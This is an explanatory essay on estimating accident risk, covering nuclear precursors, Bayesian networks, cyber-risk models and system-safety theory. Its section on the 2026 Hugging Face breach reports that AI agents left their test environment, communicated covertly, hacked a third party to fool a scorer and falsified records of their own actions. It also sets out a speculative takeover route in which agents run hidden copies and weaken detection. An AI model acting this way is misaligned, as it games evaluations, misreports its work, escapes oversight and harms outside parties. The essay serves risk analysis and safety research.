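On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio closed a valve that supplied water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling system then rapidly opened and closed nine times and stuck open, letting coolant escape. Operators misread the signals for a time but stopped the leak before it damaged the fuel.

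The NRC's analysts later gave this event a conditional probability of 10⁻³, just high enough to count as significant. To illustrate with made-up figures, if operators have a 0.05 probability of failing to close off the leak, and emergency cooling then has a 0.02 probability of being inadequate, the probability of both is 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001.

Eighteen months later a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island. Operators there also misread their instruments, so they left the leak open and cut back the emergency cooling, which defeated both protections. An analyst who multiplied 0.05 by 0.02 as if the two failures were independent would have missed this common cause.

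The National Academy of Engineering adds that Davis-Besse's managers documented the 1977 event and learned from it but told nobody outside the plant. A correct score would not have helped prevent the accident at Three Mile Island unless someone had passed on the lesson.

A 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama has the highest score, 0.4, on the NRC's list of significant precursors. An engineer using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to the seal around some cables, and one reactor lost all its emergency core cooling. The list, which the NRC updated in 2024, contains no event after February 2002.

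### From near misses to an accident rate

If each precursor has a probability of becoming an accident, the probabilities add up to an expected number of accidents. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, give the formula:

accident rate ≈ (sum of the conditional probabilities) / (years of operation)

Suppose a country's reactors have two events a year at 10⁻³ and fifty at 10⁻⁵. The estimated rate is

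2 × 0.001 + 50 × 0.00001 = 0.0025 a year

or one accident in 400 years, even if the country has never had one. With 100 reactors, this is 0.000025 per reactor per year.

The two larger events contribute 80% of the total. If the analyst has misjudged one of them and its value should be 10⁻², the rate rises to 0.0115, more than four times as high. Overlooking ten of the smaller events would lower the original rate by only 4%. Precursors therefore let analysts estimate a rate without any accidents to count, but the estimate depends on judging a few serious incidents correctly.

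The programme's first study examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 precursors. It estimated 0.0023 cases of severe core damage per reactor-year, or about one every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 0.00016, about 14 times lower. Sattison credits more reliable systems and added protection for part of the improvement, but warns against inferring long-term trends from the programme's reports, because the screening rules and models kept changing.

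Precursors can also expose gaps in the model. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that 30% of the non-negligible precursors at US nuclear plants between 2000 and 2010 involved event sequences that the NRC's models did not include.

### Counting the same accident twice

Adding up the probabilities tends to overestimate the accident rate. Suppose core damage requires both a power cut and a broken backup generator. Each reactor has a power cut once every ten years, and its generator is broken 1% of the time. The true accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per reactor-year, or one accident in 1,000 reactor-years.

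In that time there will be about 100 power cuts. Each has a 1% chance of happening while the generator is broken, so together they contribute one expected accident. The generators will also be broken for about ten years in total, and with 0.1 power cuts a year, those periods contribute about one more. The sum is two because the analyst has counted the same accident twice, once among the power cuts and once among the generator failures.

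One remedy is to assign each possible accident to only one of its precursors, for example by counting only the power cuts. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares the simple sum with three other estimators, using US events from 1990 to 1993. Nobody knows the true rate, so the comparison could show how much the estimators differed but not which was closest to it.

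Double counting can also occur within a single event. The NRC's plant models already include a small probability that each generator is out of service for maintenance. Suppose one generator is broken for 15 days and the other is under maintenance for 7 of those days. The analyst must model 7 days with both out and 8 days with only one out, and remove the usual maintenance probability from those 8 days.

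Accidents cause a related problem. Wheatley and colleagues note that the NRC gave Three Mile Island a probability of 1, because its core did melt. They consider this overcounting, since the valve might have closed and the same events might have ended harmlessly. A consistent analyst would score an accident by how likely it was to end in a meltdown, as the method already does for near misses.

### The breach of Hugging Face

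The best-documented precursor event involving AI agents is the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI describes the sequence of events in its technical report.

- **8 to 26 May.** During training, agents began leaving messages for one another in a shared software store, and some reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this activity.
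- **26 June to 7 July.** Agents taking a hacking test gained control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. The store crashed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July.
- **8 to 13 July.** Agents found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of code.
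- **16 to 21 July.** Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. An alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July led the company to discover the next day that its agents were probably responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July.
- **23 to 29 July.** OpenAI shut down the family of research models that had driven the attack.

Outside investigators studied the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Some also falsified records of their own actions, on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators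 evaluated.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, so the exact counts are less certain than the general account. OpenAI's earlier incidents and its response were outside their scope, so the dates before 7 July come mostly from the company's own investigation.

### Which conditions were present

The table compares the breach with what an AI system would need for a catastrophic and lasting loss of control.

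| Condition | In the July breach |
|---|---|
| Skill to break into a defended company | Present |
| Tendency to go beyond the assigned task | Present, in pursuit of a passing score |
| Access to outside systems | Present, against OpenAI's intentions |
| Cooperation among many agents | Present |
| Failure of monitoring | Present for about 11 days |
| Concealment from people | Partial, and aimed at the automatic scorer |
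| A goal that requires lasting power or mass harm | No evidence of one |
| Control of systems on which lives depend | Absent |
| Ability to withstand a determined shutdown | Not shown |

The breach involved some degree of capability, harmful propensity and opportunity, the three factors that Bengio and colleagues list for active loss of control. Three things kept it from becoming a catastrophe: the agents' limited goal, the choice of target and OpenAI's ability to stop the models once it understood what was happening.

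The incident also exposes a gap in the fault tree for an attack on hospitals and ports. That tree has one event for failed detection and another for failed shutdown. On 27 June, detection worked and nobody attempted a shutdown, because the people who received the alert judged it unnecessary. An analyst should add "staff see the warning and misjudge it" as a further way for the safeguards to fail, since better monitoring would do little to prevent it.

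The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found similar behaviour in experiments, where AI agents took unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 4% to 15%. The July breach doesn't provide a comparable rate because the agents recruited and influenced one another, which makes 700 agents joining one attack statistically closer to a single event than to 700 separate ones.

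However, the institute's runs completed less of the pathway to harm. An unauthorised action in a test is evidence that the agent is prone to such actions in that setting. The rate of these actions doesn't show how often they would escape a company's monitoring, whether they would lead to serious harm, or whether the agent would resist being stopped.

### What a nuclear-style number would require

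To score the July breach as the NRC would, an analyst needs the probability of the remaining steps, given what happened. Suppose there are three: the agents adopt a goal that requires lasting power, they reach systems that lives depend on, and they defeat the attempt to shut them down. An analyst who gives each step a 1% chance, given the ones before, gets a score of 10⁻⁶, barely enough to count as a precursor. Another who gives each a 30% chance gets 0.027, higher than the scores of most of the significant events on the NRC's list.

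When the NRC's analysts and a plant's operators disagree about an event's score, they can trace the disagreement to a particular assumption because both have access to the same model. People who disagree about a near miss involving an AI agent have no agreed model to settle it. There is no accepted list of the steps that remained before catastrophe, let alone a probability for each.

It is also unclear which parts of the event an analyst should treat as random. Relief valves of a known type sometimes stick, so an analyst can ask what would have happened if one had stuck. The agents' limited goal may not have been random in the same way. The same training might produce that goal every time, or a slightly different task might have led to something worse. The score could change by orders of magnitude depending on which is true.

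Turning scores into an annual rate would also be harder for AI than for reactors. Reactors of one design run for decades, so analysts can add up their reactor-years. Developers replace AI models within months, and an incident rate from one generation may not apply to the next. Analysts would have to choose a unit of exposure, such as agent-hours or completed tasks, and companies would have to publish the totals.

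### Warning or artefact

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, regards the breach as a warning of something much worse. Compared with cases from six months earlier, in which a single agent might edit a test to make its answer pass, the breach seemed to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

Cotra bases the argument on the July agents being more numerous, cooperative, ambitious and deceptive than earlier ones. After another jump of that size, agents might try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company, which Cotra expects them to be capable of within about six months. They could then bring newer models into the group and weaken the systems meant to find them, while the company handed over more of its work to AI. The post acknowledges that the July agents were not trying very hard to be stealthy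 or to pursue long-term plans, but adds that later ones might be, in which case nobody might get such a clear warning again.

On the other reading, the breach was largely a product of the test. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It had trained the main research model to be highly persistent, and many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had unintentionally been given tasks with no legitimate solution. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from the hardest 22%. OpenAI says that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Readers of Cotra's post asked why the test computers had any route to the internet, and one suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard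 to complete a task.

These facts explain how the attack escaped the test environment better than why the agents attacked. A stricter environment might have contained them, but they would still have been willing to break into another company's systems for a score. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that its training may have inadvertently reinforced some of this behaviour. If so, the behaviour could recur outside the test. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

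Companies also regularly run permissive tests when they develop AI. To find out the most a model can do, a developer has to remove some restrictions, and it does so before anyone knows how dangerous the model is. So showing that a breach depended on such a test is reassuring only if the next test will be different.

Cotra's estimate of "more than 50% of the way" is a judgement about how severe the behaviour was, but the remaining steps may include the hardest ones. An agent whose goal is a passing score has no reason to keep operating after the test ends. Moving from that goal to a lasting one might take only a small change, or it might require a kind of training that no company uses.

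Researchers could narrow the disagreement by repeating the test in a sealed environment with solvable tasks, then with the usual safeguards, and counting how often agents still exceeded their instructions. If the behaviour disappeared when every task had a solution, the second reading would gain support. If it persisted, the test settings would explain much less of it.

### Why near misses reassure people

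A near miss is evidence of danger because part of an accident happened, but people often notice only that the rest did not happen, which is evidence of safety.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked participants, including NASA staff, to evaluate the manager of an uncrewed space mission. The manager made the same questionable decisions in every version of the story, but the mission went smoothly, failed, or escaped failure only by luck. Participants judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the one whose mission went smoothly, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed.

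In another experiment, participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive through a dust storm that might wreck it. Everyone had the same information about the chance of damage, but those who knew that earlier drives through storms had done no harm were more willing to take the risk. The near misses made the risk feel smaller without giving participants a reason to lower their estimate of the chance of damage.

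Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that people become more cautious when a near miss is described as a disaster that almost happened, and less cautious when it is described as a disaster that the system withstood. OpenAI's breach can be described either way, depending on whether the writer emphasises the 41 compromised servers or the lack of any effect on OpenAI's customers.

NASA had made the same mistake with real spacecraft. Insulating foam came loose in 65 of the 79 space shuttle missions with usable pictures. Engineers at first treated this as a warning, but came to accept it as normal because the shuttles kept returning safely. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance. In 2003 a piece of foam pierced the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere.

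The safe returns were some evidence about the risk. If each foam strike had a 1 in 20 chance of destroying a shuttle, 65 strikes in a row would be harmless only about 4% of the time. If the chance were 1 in 100, they would all be harmless 52% of the time, compared with 94% if it were 1 in 1,000. So 65 harmless strikes are good evidence against a 1 in 20 risk, but only weak evidence for deciding between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. One AI breach that ended without serious harm is far weaker evidence of safety.

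After its July outage, OpenAI repaired the software flaw that the agents had used, removed their shared login credentials and restricted what they could request. But OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise at the time the significance of the agents' communication with one another. The repairs closed one route but did not stop the agents from looking for others, and the agents found one within two days of the restart.

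### Who has to report an incident

The NRC's programme depends on a law that makes plants report failures even when nobody is hurt. Aviation relies partly on voluntary reports. According to Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to a body that NASA manages. In return, they get limited protection against the regulator suspending their licence for an unintentional violation. This attracts reports that a punitive system would miss, but because pilots choose whether to report, a rise in reports doesn't show that flying has become more dangerous.

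Outsiders have begun to compile a record of AI incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants those researchers to have access to the models and their training data.

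A shared definition would make those records comparable. US guidance issued in October 2026 defines "control incidents", which gives companies a common term, though guidance doesn't by itself require anyone to report. A reporting threshold that is too high would miss important events, especially unexpected ones, and one that is too low would give analysts more trivial cases than they could usefully review.

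Existing legal duties focus mainly on harm that has already happened. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of its four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This category excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, and the agents mainly tried to deceive a scorer, so it is debatable whether the July breach qualifies.

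The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it, including two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Hugging Face breach fits the cybersecurity category more easily than any of California's categories. The May messages and the June alert came while there was still time to prevent the attack, but they probably would not have met either threshold.

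Reports also have to reach someone who can act on them. Tamuz describes how analysts reading the pilots' reports noticed that skilled crews had nearly lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they kept the prescribed distance. The warning did not reach the right officials at the regulator, and nobody acted until several accidents had occurred.

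## Putting probabilities on pathways

The breach of Hugging Face was hard to score because there is no agreed model of the steps from such an incident to a catastrophe. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* finds few published models that explain how AI hacking skills might lead to harm.

An analyst can turn a list of conditions into an estimate of expected harm per year by multiplying the number of times the pathway begins each year, the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and the harm that follows if every step occurs. The conditional probabilities are difficult to estimate because the steps usually depend on one another.

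### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of conditions joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each condition. An arrow from one condition to another means that the probability of the second depends on whether the first holds.

Suppose a company wants to know how likely its detection system and emergency shutdown are to fail together if its model begins an attack. Both depend on whether the model is good at evading oversight, as does the result of a test for that skill, so the network has an arrow from the skill to each of the three. The numbers are illustrative.

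| | Model has the skill | Model lacks the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the test | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Detection fails | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Shutdown fails | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Test gives a positive result | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Within each column, the safeguards fail independently. Both therefore fail with probability 0.25 if the model has the skill and 0.01 if it doesn't. Before the test, the overall probability is

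0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.058

Each of the two safeguards fails 18% of the time overall. An analyst who assumed their failures were independent would multiply 0.18 by 0.18 and get 0.032, just over half the correct probability that both fail.

If the test is positive, the probability that the model has the skill rises to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

and the probability that both safeguards fail rises to 0.69 × 0.25 + 0.31 × 0.01, or about 0.18. If the test is negative, the two figures fall to about 0.03 and 0.016. More negative tests could never bring the second figure below 0.01, because the safeguards sometimes fail even against a model without the skill.

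The network can also use evidence from an incident. If detection fails during a real attack, the model is probably more skilled than the company thought, so the probability that shutdown will fail rises from 0.18 to 0.32.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such networks to decide when a threat is serious enough to require a response, such as pausing a release. Their networks include defences as well as AI capabilities, so the balance between attackers and defenders affects the result.

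The arrows in a standard network can't form a loop, so the network can't represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other. The probability tables also grow quickly, from 8 probabilities for a condition that depends on three others to 1,024 for one that depends on ten.

### From a benchmark score to annual damage

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed attempt so far to put probabilities on pathways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which starts with scenarios and builds up to a simulation.

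**Choosing scenarios.** The team classified cyberattacks by attacker, target and type of attack. This gave 560 possible combinations, so they kept only those that were realistic, had happened before or seemed likely to change with AI.

**Breaking them into steps.** Each scenario has the same basic formula:

annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

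For example, 100 groups that each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage per success would cause $10 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by 20%, the total would slightly more than double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. The team then broke the probability of success down by the steps of an attack, all of which have to succeed.

They first used past incidents and statistics to estimate each factor for attackers who get no real help from AI. To check that their reviewers were paying attention, they gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three they had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This is some evidence that a reviewer would catch large mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the other nine figures were right.

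**Linking steps to benchmarks.** A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks. The team ranked the tasks in two hacking benchmarks by difficulty and selected about five from each. For each selected task, they asked experts to imagine an AI that could reliably complete that task but none harder, and to estimate the probability that an attacker using that AI would succeed at a given step.

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting such judgements. The experts first worked alone, then discussed their answers and revised them. Each answer gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay within that range. One scenario required 50 of these answers from each expert, and the process could take up to a month of part-time work.

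**Running the simulation.** A Monte Carlo simulation repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. For each repetition, the computer picked one expert, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Drawing every value from the same expert preserves the tendency of experts who are pessimistic about one factor to be pessimistic about the others. The result is a range of estimates for annual damage.

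### The effect of AI on nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, ranging from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In seven of them, expected damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, with the largest increase in email fraud. The estimates rose much further for an AI able to complete every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios.

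Human experts gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. The team approached 43 experts, and nine took part. For the other eight scenarios, the team instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security experts.

On the scenario both groups assessed, the human experts estimated a much larger increase in risk than the language model did, in places more than ten times larger. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these estimates are multiplied together, if all three were 70% lower, their product would be only 0.3³, or about 3%, of the human figure.

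The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, and the language model may have underestimated it in the other scenarios too. The human figure is also an unreliable benchmark, because a few very high values pulled its average above the middle half of the range. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was only a third of their figure for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of capability.

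In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage, AI appeared to *reduce* expected damage. The language model's explanation was that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. They calculated the average of many quantities as

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the range without AI is 1 to 100 attacks, with 10 most likely. The average is 23.5. If the language model gives a range with AI of 5 to 20, with 12 most likely, the average falls to about 12, even though the most likely number has gone up. The model often gave ranges that were too narrow, so part of the apparent reduction may come from the narrow ranges rather than from any effect of AI.

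Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders did not improve in response. Both assumptions could make the estimates too high. But experts find rare, extremely damaging attacks hard to judge, which could make the estimates too low. The "current" AI in the study is more than a year old, and later models are much better at hacking, so the figures for an AI that can complete the whole benchmark may now be more relevant.

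### Tracing pathways from both ends

SaferAI studied a few scenarios in detail. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) put more emphasis on coverage when they adapted probabilistic risk assessment, the nuclear industry's method of combining fault trees and event trees with probabilities. An assessor works through a list of an AI system's capabilities, specialist knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from familiar attacks.

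The assessor traces pathways in both directions. They might work forwards from "the system can operate software without supervision" to "it changes the schedule of a port's cranes", and backwards from "a hospital runs out of medicine" to "a port stops unloading containers". Joining the two gives a pathway they might have missed by starting from only one end. The assessor also considers harm from incompetence, such as the system scheduling the cranes badly.

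For likelihood, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a short formula:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

The answers go into bands that each cover a wide range of odds, and a ten-level scale combines likelihood with severity. When the inputs are guesses, bands are better than a figure such as 3.7%, which implies too much precision. But a band from 1% to 10% groups a 1.1% risk with a 9% risk and separates it from a 0.9% risk. The formula also fits misuse better than incompetence, since a system can cause an accident *because* it lacks a capability.

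Murray and colleagues describe this approach as systematic but warn that it could involve an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own approach is manageable because it leaves out most scenarios.

### A 12.8% chance of losing control

A preprint from June 2026 uses a bow-tie diagram to estimate the probability that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. The left side shows six threats, each with two or three barriers. The threats include rapid self-improvement, malicious misuse and deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' goals. The right side shows six consequences, such as infrastructure collapse and human extinction, with their own barriers.

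The model multiplies the starting probability of each threat by the probability that all its barriers fail. For deceptive alignment, the central values give

0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.027

The six threats together come to about 12.4%. In a simulation that drew each input from a range around its central value, the median was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

That interval is much too narrow to reflect the real uncertainty. The simulation drew every input independently, so high values for some inputs usually cancelled out low values for others. But an analyst who is too optimistic about one barrier is probably too optimistic about the rest. The total is about 4% with every input at the bottom of its range and about 30% with every input at the top.

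The structure of the diagram has problems too. The model treats the threats as separate routes, but some of them overlap. One threat is that an AI disables its off switch, which it would usually do because of another threat on the list, such as deceptive alignment. The barriers against the off-switch threat include spare off switches, so the failure of an off switch counts as both a threat and a barrier failure.

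The preprint also reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if people lose control, and concludes that measures to limit the damage would mostly work. But its formula has already multiplied the severity by the probability of losing control, which is 0.128. Dividing 1.85 by 0.128 gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the model adds up the scores of consequences that could occur together. The reported score is low mainly because the preprint estimates that loss of control is unlikely, so it is not evidence that people could limit the damage afterwards.

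Most of the inputs are opinions taken from earlier publications, including Carlsmith's estimates and a 2023 survey of AI researchers. According to the preprint's notes, many of the values do not appear in the sources and were inferred. The failure rate for containment is based partly on informal role-play in which a person playing an AI tried to persuade a "guard" to release it.

The preprint then cites its result's agreement with expert estimates, including the same survey, as support, which is largely circular. The model does show which inputs most affect its total. Varying all the starting probabilities together gives totals from 8.2% to 17.9%, while varying the alignment barriers gives only 11.5% to 14.1%. But these results depend on the range the preprint chose for each input, so they can't show whether alignment research matters less in the real world.

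### What 22 experts left unsettled

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its authors include Wisakanto and members of SaferAI, so it is not an outside review of the field, but it is candid about the weaknesses of their methods.

There is no consensus on which kind of diagram suits which risk. Fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks make different assumptions, so two teams that study the same danger may produce results that are hard to compare. Dependence between factors is also hard to include, because five factors have 10 possible pairwise correlations and ten factors have 45. Most current models assume no correlations, although an AI that improves at one step of an attack will probably improve at others.

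The participants saw no need for a single best model. Jackson and colleagues suggest running several models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. Agreement among the models would be reassuring, but less so if they all relied on the same experts or benchmark.

Nobody could say how many scenarios would be enough. Any selection leaves some out, so many current estimates are probably lower bounds on the total risk. Adding detail to a scenario doesn't necessarily improve an estimate. The participants doubted that the available data could support complex models, which may look precise while depending on many poorly founded guesses.

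They were also unsure whose estimates to use. Very few people understand both AI and, say, biological weapons. Skilled general forecasters are easier to find, but may not know enough about the technical steps. Language models are cheap and fast, and some participants wanted to test them further. However, a language model that estimates the danger of AI is judging systems much like itself, and a future model might have an incentive to distort its answers.

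Validating the models was the hardest problem, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check them against. The participants proposed checking parts of a model instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give some people access to an AI, withhold it from others, and compare how well the two groups do on the same task.

RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* illustrates both the value and the difficulty of putting probabilities on pathways. Novices who completed a hacking challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, compared with 1.4 times faster for people with technical training. But the differences were not statistically significant and may have been due to chance. The AI also refused some requests from half of the participants who used it, so the results partly reflect its safeguards.

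Workshop participants favoured updating a model when the evidence changes, for instance after a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI. To do this, modellers would have to record the assumption behind each number and what would show it to be wrong.

### What the EU asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires companies that sign it to model and estimate systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues explain that the modelling requirement, in Measure 3.3, applies to providers of the most advanced models, those that the AI Act classifies as posing systemic risk. The risks the code names as systemic are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

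The code calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them. This leaves open most of the questions that divided the workshop, including which diagram to use, how many scenarios to include, where the estimates should come from and how to check them. Two companies could make very different assumptions about the same danger and both argue that they had complied. But a flexible standard can improve as the methods do, whereas a detailed rule written in 2025 might have locked in a poor method.

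California's law is more specific about the size of the harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But it leaves developers to decide how to assess the probability.

### Whether the numbers help

Supporters of numerical risk estimates point to aviation, where American regulators require that a failure that would prevent safe flight occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying. AI companies' safety frameworks instead require safeguards when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, but without an estimate of the risk, nobody can tell whether those safeguards reduce it enough.

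Aircraft manufacturers can test parts and count flight hours, while AI developers would have to rely mostly on opinion. A limit of "one in a million" is of little use if the risk estimate compared with it could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. But some decisions need less accuracy. Two models may give different totals for the damage from cyberattacks, yet both show that improving one defence would prevent more of it than improving another. That would be enough to decide how to spend a security budget, provided that neither model left out an important route.

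Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues argue that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute, whereas a prediction of ten times more damage would look wrong if losses stayed level. They acknowledge that real trends are hard to interpret because AI and cybercrime are changing at the same time. They therefore hope to publish predictions of uplift studies' results before the studies begin, which would be a fairer test.

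A more basic objection is that the modelling may add nothing. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a critic guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than asking about every step, especially if the experts knew more about the AI than its benchmark scores. A project member conceded that relying on two benchmarks was probably the project's main limitation, and that experts had sometimes found a benchmark task irrelevant to the step they had to estimate. The project is adding other evidence, such as incident records and more realistic hacking tests.

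The critic may be right about accuracy. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts who judge a whole attack can account for routes that a list of steps leaves out. But a single overall figure doesn't show which step to defend. An analyst can ask for both kinds of estimate and investigate any gap between them. If experts put the chance of a successful attack at 20% but their estimates for the steps multiply to 2%, either the model has missed a route or the experts have misjudged something.

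Omitting pathways from a model weakens a finding that the risk is acceptable more than a finding that it is too high. Suppose a regulator will tolerate $1 billion of expected damage a year, and a model of nine scenarios gives $3 billion. If the estimates for those scenarios are sound, the risk is too high, whatever the model has left out. If the model gives $300 million, the regulator can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, because the missing scenarios might add more than $700 million.

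Even the estimates for the included scenarios could be too low, because they all depend on capability tests, which an AI may fail despite having the skill. Murray and colleagues expect that accounting for this possibility would affect the results more than any other factor, but their models don't yet do so.

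## Harm without a failed part

A fault tree explains a disaster by listing the things that have to go wrong. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a complex system can produce a disaster even when every part does its job. She thinks safety depends on how the parts interact. An analyst who studies each part separately may therefore miss the danger.

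### A lander that switched off its engines

NASA launched the Mars Polar Lander in January 1999 and lost it during landing. Nobody knows for certain what happened, but Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* describes the most likely sequence of events.

1. The lander used engines to slow its descent. They had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the lander might tip over.
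2. Each of the three legs had a sensor to detect the ground. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors gave a brief false signal, as engineers knew they would.
3. The software treated this signal as a touchdown.
4. At a height of 40 metres, the software began to act on the sensor data and shut down the engines. The lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

The legs and sensors behaved normally. The software met its written requirements, which did not mention the false signal. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, suggest that the requirements omitted the signal because the software was not supposed to be running when the legs unfolded. But the programmers had decided to start it early to spread out the processor's work.

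Leveson calls this a component interaction accident. More reliable sensors would not have prevented it, because the false signal was part of their normal behaviour. A spare computer with the same software would not have helped either. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, a guidance computer and its backup both shut down, as designed, after receiving the same unexpected number. In the beta-factor model, β is 1 for such a design error, because the backup has all the original's design errors.

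Leveson separates reliability, which means meeting a specification, from safety, which means avoiding unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking poison. Similarly, an AI model that always does what its user asks is reliable, but it isn't safe if the user wants help with an attack.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of Three Mile Island. He asked whether a system had two features. The first is interactive complexity, which means that the system's parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't easily see. The second is tight coupling, which means that one event leads so quickly to the next that there is little time to intervene.

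A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, since confusion in one department seldom stops the others from working. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so small faults will sometimes combine faster than operators can understand them. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

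The accidents Perrow describes usually start with small failures, while those Leveson describes may involve none. Perrow also concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, whereas Leveson thinks better engineering can make complex systems safer. But both warn that extra safeguards add complexity and can cause accidents. An analyst can easily miss this in a fault tree, because an extra safeguard under an AND gate can only lower the calculated risk unless the analyst also adds the new routes to an accident that the safeguard creates. For example, a monitoring program that can read all of a company's files is also a valuable target for a thief.

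The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face had both of Perrow's features, because OpenAI's agents communicated in ways nobody had planned and quickly got round the company's repairs. But the agents also exploited software flaws, so the breach was not a pure case of harm without a failed part.

### STPA in four steps

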